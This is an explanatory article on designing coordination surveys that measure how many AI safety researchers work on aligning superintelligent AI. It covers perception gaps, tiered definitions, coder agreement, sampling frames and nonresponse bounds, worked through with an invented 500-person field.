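# Surveys that measure how much of the AI research community is working on a shared safety problem

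## What these surveys measure and why a field can misjudge itself

In a coordination survey, researchers report what they work on and, usually, estimate what everyone else in their field works on. The aim is to help researchers, their funders and their employers divide the work better. The term is a descriptive label rather than the name of an established method. No published survey appears to have collected both kinds of information from AI researchers about a particular safety problem, so the evidence on how well such a survey would work comes from psychology, studies of other sciences, and AI surveys that collected part of this information.

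AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is one part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes alignment as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with what people intend or value. Researchers also use the word for the work of making AI systems pursue the aims, or follow the instructions, that their developers intend. This work happens at universities, nonprofit groups and frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models.

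People in this field choose what to work on partly by guessing what others are doing. A doctoral student who believes the labs have fifty people on a problem will probably pick a different one. The student may be wrong and usually has no way to check.

### Reported effort, predicted effort and the gap between them

Suppose a field has 500 AI safety researchers, 300 at frontier labs and 200 outside them. A survey is meant to measure how many of them work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Its organisers write to all 500, and 200 answer.

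Of those 200, 40 say that they do some work on the task. That is the reported effort: 20%. The organisers also ask each respondent what percentage of the whole field does some work on the task, and the answers average 30%. That is the predicted effort. The perception gap is the difference:

perception gap = predicted effort − reported effort = 30% − 20% = +10 percentage points

The gap is positive when the field overestimates how much of its effort goes to the task and negative when it underestimates this.

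Both figures have to be in the same unit. The 20% is a headcount share, the percentage of researchers who do any work on the task. If those 40 of the 200 researchers spend an average of two fifths of their time on it, they are equivalent to 16 full-time researchers, and the time share is 8%. Subtracting that 8% from the predicted 30%, which is a headcount share, would give a gap of 22 points instead of the correct 10.

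This subtraction is standard in social psychology. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?*, a guide to the college's own student surveys, compares the average of people's own answers with the average of their guesses about the group, and requires a sample that represents the group. In the invented field, 300 people did not answer. If people who work on the task were more likely to reply than those who do not, 20% is too high and the real gap is wider than 10 points.

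Both reported and predicted effort are needed to show whether the field misjudges itself in a way that better information could correct. Reported effort alone would show a funder how few researchers work on the problem, but not why. If everyone already knows that only one researcher in five works on it, publishing the figure won't persuade more people to join, and pay, career prospects or the difficulty of the problem are more likely to be keeping them away. Predicted effort alone can't show whether researchers' guesses are accurate.

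The average guess can mislead. If the true share is 20%, and half the respondents guess 5% while the other half guess 35%, the average is correct but every respondent is off by 15 points. Survey reports should therefore give the spread of the guesses as well as the average.

### Why opinions will not do instead

Many surveys of experts ask for opinions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or which kinds of research deserve more support. A coordination survey asks what researchers do, which can differ widely from what they favor. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (Ferguson, Littman and colleagues, 2023) asked economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists about two practices meant to make research easier to check. Of those surveyed, 88% supported posting data or code online, but only 52% had ever done it. For pre-registration, which means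 publicly recording a hypothesis or an analysis plan in advance, 58% supported it and 25% had done it. Estimating how many researchers used either practice from how many supported it would have given a figure far too high. The correlation between supporting a practice and having used it was a modest 0.32 in both cases.

Ferguson and colleagues also asked their respondents to estimate what percentage of their discipline used each practice, which makes the study similar to a coordination survey. The average guess for posting data or code was below the reported rate in all four disciplines. The self-reports were about 80% accurate when checked against public records, so exaggeration does not explain much of the gap. The guesses may be more accurate than the gap suggests, because about half the respondents had published in their discipline's top journals, and such people may post their data more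 often than their colleagues do.

### How a field comes to misjudge its own effort

One cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for acting when more others could act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. During the discussion, the students heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

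The students believed that others were listening but could not find out what those others were doing. Darley and Latané argue that a person in this position can assume that somebody else is already helping and that more help would be redundant. A safety researcher with 499 colleagues, most of whom she has never met, is in a similar position. The experiment had only 13 students in each of the 85% and 31% conditions, and people choose research topics over months rather than seconds. It therefore shows how the mistake can arise but provides little evidence of how often researchers make it.

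If each of five listeners independently helps with probability 0.31, the chance that the victim gets help from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵, or about 84%, which is practically the same as with a lone listener. When Darley and Latané applied this formula to their response times, they found that the victim mainly got help later. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all. One helper is enough for a seizure, but a research problem may need fifty people for several years.

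*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* offers a rival explanation, that each bystander is best off if someone else responds and so deliberately holds back when the others seem certain to step in. Under both explanations, the decision depends on beliefs about other people, which is why the survey includes the prediction question. The explanations differ more in what they imply for publishing the results. News that too few people are working on the task might prompt a researcher who had merely felt no responsibility to act, but a strategic researcher, knowing that everyone else has read the same news, might wait for others to act first.

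Organisers could not rely on asking people why they don't work on the task. Students in Darley and Latané's experiment said they had been aware of the other listeners but, wrongly, that this had not affected what they did.

A field can also make the same mistake through pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think or do. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, defines it by a difference between averages, so a group whose overestimates and underestimates cancel out does not qualify.

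The phrase goes back to *Students' Attitudes*, Katz and Allport's 1931 study of Syracuse University. Students there often attributed the exclusion of unpopular groups from their fraternities to public opinion rather than to their own feelings. The 2023 review describes this as a case in which most white fraternity members had no private objection to admitting racial minorities but wrongly believed that most other members did. Katz and Allport's own summary doesn't fit that account well. They found that at most 5% of students would admit Black students to close social relationships, and they suspected that students were partly using public opinion as an excuse.

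Student drinking is a cleaner example. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student, which cannot be true of a representative group as a whole. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, cite this result alongside an earlier survey in which fewer than 20% of students chose a permissive statement about drinking as their own view, while over 60% chose one as the view of the campus, a perception gap of more than 40 points. That gap concerns what students approved of, whereas a coordination survey measures what people do. Schroeder and Prentice distinguish the two, and mention separate research in which students also misjudged how much their peers drank.

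A large group can badly misjudge itself because nobody can observe everyone, so people generalise from the members they happen to see. According to the 2023 review, the most visible members are often those who hold the group's distinctive values most strongly. If the researchers who write and speak most about AI safety are also the most focused on aligning very capable systems, a newcomer could easily assume they are typical.

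The error can run in either direction. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study of 11 countries, compared the share of people who thought climate change was mainly human-caused with their compatriots' guesses of that share. The guesses were too low in seven countries (by about 12 percentage points in Brazil) and too high in the other four (by about 17 points in China). The direction of the gap in AI safety therefore has to be measured.

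Estimates are also difficult because companies do not publish everything. Suppose 25 lab researchers in the invented field have spent a year on a training method for the task, and their employer treats it as a trade secret. An outsider who finds no papers might count zero people, while another who assumes that a rich company must have a large team on something so important might guess a hundred. Staff at rival labs know little more. People may therefore guess too low or too high, depending on what they assume about unpublished work.

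Finally, one label can cover different activities. "Working on alignment" may mean looking for methods that would still hold for systems far more capable than people, or it may mean making current chatbots more honest. A researcher who does the second kind of work may think of the first, more demanding definition when asked about herself, and answer no. When asked about the field, she may think of everyone whose job title contains "alignment", and guess 40%. Her two answers create a large gap even if she knows exactly what all her colleagues do. This confusion arose in response to *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post. The post put the number of people directly aligning superintelligent AI at almost nobody, and one reply counted a few hundred doing direct alignment work.

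### What the two errors cost

Suppose the 200 respondents are typical, so that 100 of the 500 researchers do some work on the task. One researcher would switch to it if she thought fewer than 120 people were working on it. She shares the average guess of 30%, or 150 people, so she doesn't switch, although she would have if she had known the true figure. If enough researchers are like her, the problem is neglected while each of them believes that enough people are working on it.

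Now suppose the average guess is 10%, or 50 people. A second researcher would switch to the task only if fewer than 80 people were working on it. He believes the guess and switches, though he would have done more good elsewhere. A funder who also believes it pays a new team to build a tool that another team has already built.

Duplicated work on a safety problem usually produces something useful, if only a check on the first result, whereas neglect may go unnoticed until people need the answer. This is a reason to worry more about overestimating how many researchers work on the problem than about underestimating it. But an error in either direction does no harm if it changes nobody's decision. A researcher who would switch to the problem if fewer than 300 people worked on it would do so whether the number was 100 or 150.

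This reasoning also assumes that researchers avoid a problem when they think many others are working on it, but they may be drawn to it instead. In Prentice and Miller's research, male students' own attitudes shifted over time towards what they wrongly believed was the campus norm. Young researchers might likewise choose a problem that seems popular because they expect to find supervisors and jobs there. Overestimating how many people work on the problem would then attract researchers, and correcting the estimate could drive some of them away. Knowing the size of the gap is not enough to tell which kind of researcher is more common.

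Some decisions depend on common knowledge of the correct figure, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Nobody can think through an endless series, and *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people track only a few layers of it and otherwise rely on public events, which everyone can see everyone else witnessing. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas and colleagues, 2014) found that more people risked a joint venture with a partner when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners.

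Suppose 30 researchers in the invented field would each join a shared project on the task if at least 20 others did. All 30 may privately know that the task has too few people and still not join, because none of them can tell that the others have noticed. Publishing the survey where the whole field will read it removes that obstacle, but sending each researcher the same figure in a confidential memo would not.

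## Deciding what counts as working on the task

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who both work on AI safety, published a short forum post titled "Almost nobody is working on alignment". They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. As far as they knew, this was false, and they wanted everyone else to know that.

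The post now called *PSA* has a short list of people working directly on the problem. It includes the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit pursuing a research idea of Paul Christiano's; "probably" Sequent, a group that had gone public the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; scattered people at universities or working independently; and two question marks. Nguyen and Barnett wrote that much of the remaining community does indirect work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy, and researching control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. They thought research on understanding misalignment might partly count.

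They later retitled the post, conceding that the original title was needlessly provocative, and the claim now covers only people "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They added that much or perhaps all other safety work also aims at aligned superintelligence, but less directly. They weren't calling anyone's choice of work a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They had no firm view on where to draw the line and thought it made little difference to their main point. It matters a great deal for a survey, though, because moving the line can change the count from a handful of people to several hundred.

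### What the replies disagreed about

Christiano replied that probably a few hundred people were doing what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on how to supervise increasingly capable models, how models apply their training to new situations, and mechanistic interpretability (working out what the computations inside a model do). Much of this research uses today's models, but Christiano expects many of its techniques and lessons to stay important as systems become more powerful. He called it a definitional stretch to exclude incremental work on the grounds that it might not scale indefinitely.

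He values the more ambitious research. He rates ARC's work among the most promising, and he thinks machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalue work on foundations. Two people can therefore agree on which research is valuable and still get very different counts of how many people work on alignment.

Other readers made most of the arguments for the shorter list. One suggested that researchers may learn little about superintelligent systems from what works on current ones, and that people trying to align current systems will drift towards methods that work only because those systems are weak, though this reader was unsure how far to believe the argument. Another preferred theoretical work, despite expecting it to fail, because nobody can run experiments on aligning a superintelligence without first building one, which could be fatal.

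Two readers also questioned the list's consistency. It included some of Google DeepMind's research on debate, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell which of them is right. One reader, who agreed with the post's main point, could not see why debate qualified when similar work on current models did not. This reader argued that debate will not work for systems of unlimited capability and that it only produces a reward signal for training, which doesn't by itself give a system the right aims. The other asked why ARC's attempt to explain neural networks counted while attempts that build on existing interpretability methods did not, and working with current frontier models seemed to be enough to disqualify a researcher.

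Several readers thought the list had missed people. Members of CORAL, AE Studio and Geodesic Research suggested their own organisations, and others asked about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Owain Evans's group. Some of these may not meet the list's definition. But two people writing from memory would miss somebody under any definition, and a survey can fix such omissions.

### Four choices for whoever writes the definition

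The main disagreement in June was over whether work on current systems counts. Researchers also disagree about how well aligned those systems are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In a later post, *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that modern systems are not aligned with human intent. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Funders who worry about that outcome need to know how many people are working on methods that would still work if existing ones failed, while funders who expect existing methods to hold if labs apply them well need a larger count that includes the people applying them.

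"Future systems" is ambiguous. The reader who objected to debate distinguished methods for AI of any capability from methods for the earliest superintelligent systems. Aligning the earliest ones might be much easier, and might be enough if those systems then had time to work out how to align their successors. A respondent who believes this could sincerely say she works on superintelligent alignment, even if none of her work would satisfy someone who wants a method for AI of any capability.

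The definition also has to say how direct a contribution must be. A policy researcher who wins a year's delay gives alignment researchers an extra year, so a definition that counted every indirect contribution would include nearly the whole field. One reader of the June post proposed the term "meta-alignment" for work that may prove useful to alignment but has no concrete plan for achieving it, and applied it to most of the work of several well-known groups. A workable rule is to count a project only if its output would itself form part of a method for aligning a system. Employers may prefer a looser rule. When Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an outside estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic, the company objected that safety was embedded in all its key teams.

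Survey designers also have to choose whether to define the work by what researchers intend or by what they do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, uses intention, covering technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". Suppose two engineers run the same experiment on making a chatbot more honest, one to reduce customer complaints and the other to learn how honesty survives further training. A definition based on intention counts only the second. Respondents can report their intentions, so this definition suits a survey, but nobody can check the answers against published papers, and respondents who want to look useful will be tempted to claim the grander aim. A definition based on method is easier to check, but whoever writes it has to decide in advance which methods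 are relevant to superintelligence, and researchers disagree about that.

Finally, a project may build aligned systems or detect misaligned ones. Christiano accepts that the distinction is reasonable, but he thinks it is counterintuitive to say that people doing detection aren't working on alignment. He said that if someone asked him for the best way to work on alignment, he might recommend developing "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Whether a survey includes detection affects whether it counts many people, because evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, had become a large area by 2025. Arb Research gave them their own top-level section that year, and *Evals* (2025), its page on them, lists 34 papers on capabilities, 13 on autonomy and 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation.

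A definition can also be so broad that it excludes almost nothing. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sorted the large majority of current alignment research into understanding and shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. A reader strongly disagreed, arguing that most of what people call alignment research consists of building practice tasks that reward a model for vaguely good behaviour, which fits none of the three categories. Christiano answered that he did include adjusting such tasks among existing techniques. The reader replied that nearly all alignment research would then fit the first category, but only because such adjustment, together with the initial training of models, makes up most of machine learning. A survey that used such a broad category would measure the size of the AI industry.

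### A definition in three tiers

No single definition will satisfy both Christiano and the readers who defended the short list, but a survey's organisers can write several, each containing the one before, and report a figure for each.

In the invented field, each of the 40 respondents who said they did some work on the task used their own definition of what counts. Suppose the organisers now ask all 200 respondents to describe their projects in a few sentences, and then decide from the descriptions which projects qualify. A respondent counts if at least one of their projects qualifies.

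| Definition | A project qualifies if | Respondents | Headcount share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | it develops a method for aligning AI systems far more capable than people, and the method should keep working however capable they become | 10 | 5% |
| Middle | it meets the narrow definition, or it develops or tests a way of making AI systems pursue intended aims or follow instructions, and the researcher can name a result that should carry over to systems more capable than people | 50 | 25% |
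| Broad | it meets the middle definition, or it makes AI systems of any kind better aligned, or it studies, detects or contains misalignment | 120 | 60% |

The other 80 respondents work on topics such as policy and misuse. If the respondents are typical, the field has 25 people on the task under the narrow definition, 125 under the middle one and 300 under the broad one. Depending on the definition, it could be right to say that almost nobody in this field is working on the task or that a few hundred people are.

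The choice can even reverse the perception gap. The respondents' guesses about the field averaged 30%, in answer to a question that did not define the task. Set against the three shares, that gives:

- narrow: 30% − 5% = +25 percentage points
- middle: 30% − 25% = +5 percentage points
- broad: 30% − 60% = −30 percentage points

An organiser could choose to announce from the same data either that the field is badly overconfident or that it is badly underconfident. None of the three results properly measures a perception gap, because nobody knows what the people who guessed 30% were counting as work on the task. Respondents need to see the same written definition when they report their own work and when they predict everyone else's.

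The organisers make the middle definition their headline measure and publish the other two figures beside it. The middle definition includes experiments on current models, where much of the relevant work happens, but requires some connection to the task. This requirement has a weakness, since an optimistic researcher will find a result that "should carry over" more easily than a pessimistic one doing the same experiments. Asking researchers to write the result down at least lets someone else judge it. The organisers should settle these choices before they see any answers, or they will be tempted to pick the definition that gives the more striking headline.

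### Trying it on sample projects

A definition that looks clear can fail on the first real project it is applied to. Before sending out the survey, the organisers can write short descriptions of imaginary projects, including some that are hard to classify, and check whether each one counts under the definition.

| Sample project | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a training method would keep a system honest at any level of capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
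| Testing debate on current models, to learn whether it could help people supervise more capable ones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a chatbot to admit ignorance, with no aim beyond its next release | No | No | Yes |
| Making a small model deceptive in order to study how deception arises | No | No | Yes |
| Scanning a coding agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage | No | No | Yes |
| Measuring whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | No | No | No |
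| Drafting a law on reporting AI accidents | No | No | No |

Christiano would probably object to the fourth row, since the deceptive model is the kind of model organism he might recommend. The organisers could move it into the middle tier by expanding that tier's definition to include the study of misalignment. The tier would then grow, and they would have to decide where to put the sabotage monitor, which also produces information about misalignment. There may be no right answer, but the organisers should write down what they decide.

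Other cases call for a rule that respondents describe only the work they do themselves. Suppose a researcher builds a tool that reveals a model's hidden goals, and a colleague uses it to retrain the model. Both might say they correct misalignment, although her project only detects it. Under the rule, she belongs in the broad tier and he can qualify for the middle one. People who work closely together may find this distinction artificial, but without the rule, one person's retraining project could bring a whole department into the middle tier.

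### Checking that two people would classify the work alike

The 25% figure may depend partly on who reads the descriptions. To check, the organisers give 100 of the respondents' descriptions to two people, called coders, who separately decide whether each respondent meets the middle definition.

| | Coder B: qualifies | Coder B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: qualifies | 20 | 5 | 25 |
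| Coder A: does not | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 descriptions, which sounds good. But most respondents don't qualify, and two coders who both said "no" most of the time would agree often even if neither had read a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Coder A accepts 25% of the descriptions and coder B accepts 30%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept a description with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and both would reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, so pₑ is 0.60. Then

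κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People often treat anything above about 0.6 as respectable, but that threshold is only a convention, and with 100 descriptions the margin of error runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.80. The totals in the table may be more useful to the organisers than the kappa. Coder A would report a headcount share of 25% and coder B would report 30%. The average guess was also 30%, so the 5-point gap between that guess and the middle definition's 25% would have disappeared if coder B had done the coding.

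Raw agreement is most misleading when few people qualify. Suppose that under the narrow definition each coder accepts five of the 100 descriptions, but both accept only two of the same ones. They agree on 94 descriptions, more than before, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, and kappa is only about 0.37. Kappa tends to fall when a category is rare, even if the coders are just as careful, so the low figure doesn't prove that the wording is bad. But both coders accepted only two of the eight people whom at least one accepted, so the evidence would only weakly support a claim that 5% of the field meets the narrow definition.

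The coders should then go through their disagreements, rewrite the rules that caused them, and code descriptions they haven't yet discussed. Reusing the old ones would mostly test their memories. A third person can settle any remaining disagreements.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the definition is sensible, since two people from the same team may share assumptions. It would be better to recruit one coder who sympathises with the short list in *PSA* and another who sympathises with Christiano's reply. Some cases will still be hard to classify. ARC was the clearest entry on the June list, and Christiano presents its work as a backup in case more conventional research, including research on how models generalise, fails. A reader of *Returning to ARC* thought that ARC's work was "unambiguously" research on how models generalise. Christiano agreed that this was a fair description but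 maintained that ARC's approach differed in an important way.

### What a taxonomy does to the count

Organisers who want more detail than three tiers can sort projects into research areas. The 2025 Shallow Review sorts all technical safety research into about 70 "agendas". *Methodology*, its account of the team's process, says that an agenda may hold together because of similar methods, similar aims, or something about its leaders and collaborators. The team collected about 3,300 candidate links, used language models to filter and sort them roughly, then checked and reclassified the results by hand. It also tried having AI revise the categories to fit the papers, without much success. The team split and merged agendas as it went, and asked ten friends and then 50 technical researchers to look over the draft.

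That is much more work than Nguyen and Barnett's list, but Arb Research has a different purpose, which is to help people find their way around the field. *Methodology* gives no figure for how often two team members would have put the same paper under the same agenda. The team used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. It says it mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about, so early or secret work is probably missing.

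The review also guesses how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on many of the agendas, where one FTE is one person working full time. Arb Research puts "iterative alignment", the adjustment of models' outputs that most labs do after initial training, at more than 500 "in some sense". It puts control at 5 to 50, and research on how stories about AI influence the models trained on them at 1 to 10. Counting or excluding iterative alignment could therefore change the total more than the decisions on dozens of smaller agendas. The ranges are wide, and the people doing the work can often give more precise figures. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gave Alex Altair's research group 1 to 10 FTEs, Altair replied that the average for the year was 2. He also corrected the review's classification of his work, removing one of the problems the work was listed as addressing.

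Adding up the agendas would not give the size of the field, because the same people and papers can appear under several of them. One OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, appears under character training, the comparison of models before and after further training, and emergent misalignment (in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is listed under at least three agendas. The lists of names also don't show who works on an agenda full time. The one in *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers.

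The same thing would happen in the invented field. Suppose the 50 respondents who meet the middle definition fall under three agendas, with 30 in one, 25 in another and 20 in the last. That makes 75 entries, because some people appear more than once, and dividing 75 by 200 gives a headcount share of 37.5% instead of 25%. The organisers can let respondents choose any number of agendas if the total counts each person once. To add up effort across agendas, they should ask respondents to divide their working time into shares that sum to 100%.

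Sorting the same research differently produces different totals. Arb Research also groups its agendas by the problem they might help to solve, and *Orthodox Problems* (2025) puts 24 of them under the difficulty of specifying human values but only six under the tendency of AI systems to resist shutdown or modification. These counts may not reflect a fourfold difference in effort, because the first problem may be vaguer or its agendas smaller. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, instead sorts the field by research area. Its author warns that some areas overlap and that the result probably favours the ones the author knows best.

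Changes to a taxonomy also make it hard to follow a field over time. The 2024 review divided research first into control and understanding. In 2025 the main division was between work that treats a model as a black box and work that examines its internals, and the team expects to adapt the categories again. The number of links rose from about 300 to about 800 that year, although the team puts the field's growth at only around 20% a year and says it also searched more thoroughly. The organisers of an annual coordination survey will face the same pressure to update their definitions. When they change one, they should classify that year's answers under both the old and the new wording, so that readers can tell how much of any rise comes from people changing what they work on.

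## Choosing whom to survey and allowing for those who do not answer

Once the organisers have a definition, they need a list of people to invite, which statisticians call a sampling frame. In the invented field, the list includes all 500 researchers. Nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers, or even of AI researchers in general. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) could not find a ready-made list for their University College London (UCL) survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, so they built one from researchers who had papers online.

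Real organisers have to use whatever lists exist, and every list leaves somebody out.

| Frame | Whom it reaches | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at machine learning conferences | Researchers who publish papers, on any topic | Lab staff whose work stays secret, people who publish only on forums, newcomers without a paper |
| Staff lists of safety organisations | Employees of known groups, including those who rarely publish | Safety teams inside labs, academics with one safety project, independent researchers |
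| Forum readers | Students, newcomers and independent researchers | Researchers who don't read the forum or don't see the post |
| Event attendees | Well-connected people who can travel | People without an invitation, a visa or the money to go |
| A lab's own staff list | Everyone at that lab, whether or not they publish | Everyone else, including staff at labs that refuse to take part |

Conference authors are often surveyed because their names are public and their papers often list an email address. But most respondents tend to be academics. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed machine learning researchers and found that 82.8% of respondents were academics and 22.7% worked in industry (some evidently did both). About half the academics were PhD students. A similar sample would poorly represent a field like the invented one, where 60% of researchers work at labs.

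A hand-picked sample of experts can still be unrepresentative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, each with at least two years' professional experience or three substantial pieces of work. Among those who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine, or 4%, at frontier AI companies. The experience requirement also excluded beginners, who may be the most willing to change topic.

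Forum readers are easy to recruit, but nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so researchers can't calculate a response rate. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), which recruited programmers partly through Reddit, Discord and Slack, had this problem. Open recruitment also favours enthusiasts. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* covered effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and concluded that it had reached a larger share of highly engaged members than of less engaged ones. If the most enthusiastic readers of an AI safety forum are also the most likely to work on superintelligence, a survey posted there will overstate how many people do that work.

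Invitations to named people can also be passed on to others. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, got only 53 replies despite extensive outreach, and its organisers could not rule out that recipients had forwarded it. A personal link that works only once prevents most of this. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used personal links in 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which combined several sampling frames, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

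If a lab cooperates, its staff list solves the problem of missing names, but its employees still have to answer. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) emailed 8,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and offered a raffle for ten $50 gift cards. Only 14.9% replied, and removing incomplete, careless and ineligible responses left 860. Safety staff might be even more reluctant to describe confidential projects, especially if they suspect a manager will see their answers.

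The best sampling frame for a coordination survey is probably all these lists combined, with duplicates removed. The organisers should record which lists each person was on, because they can use the overlaps to estimate how many people are on none of them.

### Two large surveys of AI researchers

The UCL survey and an earlier one, run in 2023 by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, give an idea of what organisers can expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the earlier survey. Both teams mainly wanted opinions and forecasts, but they recruited very differently.

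| | UCL | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | June–July 2024 | October 2023 |
| Frame | Authors of AI papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 | People who published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues |
| Invitations | 99,516 | 20,066, of which 1,607 failed to arrive |
| Payment | None | $50 or an equivalent reward |
| Reminders | Two | At least four |
| Responses | 7,595 started, 5,318 completed, 4,260 analysed | 2,778 answered something, 2,650 finished |
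| Published response rate | 7.6% | 15% |

The two published response rates were calculated differently. O'Donovan and colleagues divided the number of people who started the survey by the number they invited. Grace and colleagues counted people who answered at least one question, and left failed addresses out of the total. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a reply to critics of the AI Impacts surveys, puts UCL's rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed. Dividing completed surveys by invitations gives 5.3% for UCL and 13.2% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts' rate is still much higher, but some of the people UCL invited had papers, and perhaps email addresses, that were four years old.

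Money probably explains part of the difference. AI Impacts first offered the $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and AI Impacts then offered the reward to everyone. In a 2019 survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues promised one respondent in ten a $250 gift card and got answers from 17% of 3,030 conference authors. A vague invitation on its own may get fewer responses. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers sent conference authors a neutral email that described the survey only as being about AI, and 6.2% of those who received it ended up in the sample.

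Neither large sampling frame would suit a coordination survey on its own. Suppose all 500 researchers in the invented field were among the 165,226 authors that the UCL team identified. A random sample of 99,516 authors would include about 300 of them. If 4.3% gave usable answers, the organisers would hear from about 13 safety researchers, of whom perhaps three would work on the task.

### The argument over the 2023 sample

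The best-known result of the AI Impacts survey was that half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Critics suspected that the sample overrepresented worried researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to answer because many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey's six venues included none of the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and guessed that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to answer. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI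 authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey.

Grace replied that the invitation had mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to it would still be 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI, and so had no obvious reason to seek out the survey.

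Her team had also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, which fits Mitchell's guess about junior people.

These replies defend a median opinion well, but they would be much weaker for a headcount. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. In a coordination survey, they are the people being counted. If 5% of a field works on safety and these researchers respond at twice the rate of their colleagues, they will make up 9.5% of respondents. The survey will then report nearly double the true share, although a median opinion might hardly change.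 Grace checked the median by leaving out everyone with a strong interest in the topic, but doing the same in a headcount would leave almost nobody to count.

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in June 2026 Grace's post was still promising the results.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

The organisers in the invented field had a response rate of 40%, far higher than in either large survey. Under the middle definition, 50 of the 200 respondents, or 25%, were working on the task. If none of the 300 non-respondents works on it, the true headcount share is 50 out of 500, or 10%. If all of them do, it is 350 out of 500, or 70%.

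In general, if a fraction r of the field answers and a fraction p of respondents say yes, the true share lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r)

The distance between the two bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer. It is 60 percentage points here, and would be about 85 points for a yes-or-no question with AI Impacts' response rate. The true share lies between the bounds as long as the respondents' answers are right and the list is complete, but the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Here, the average guess about the field was 30%, so the perception gap could be anywhere from +20 to −40 points.

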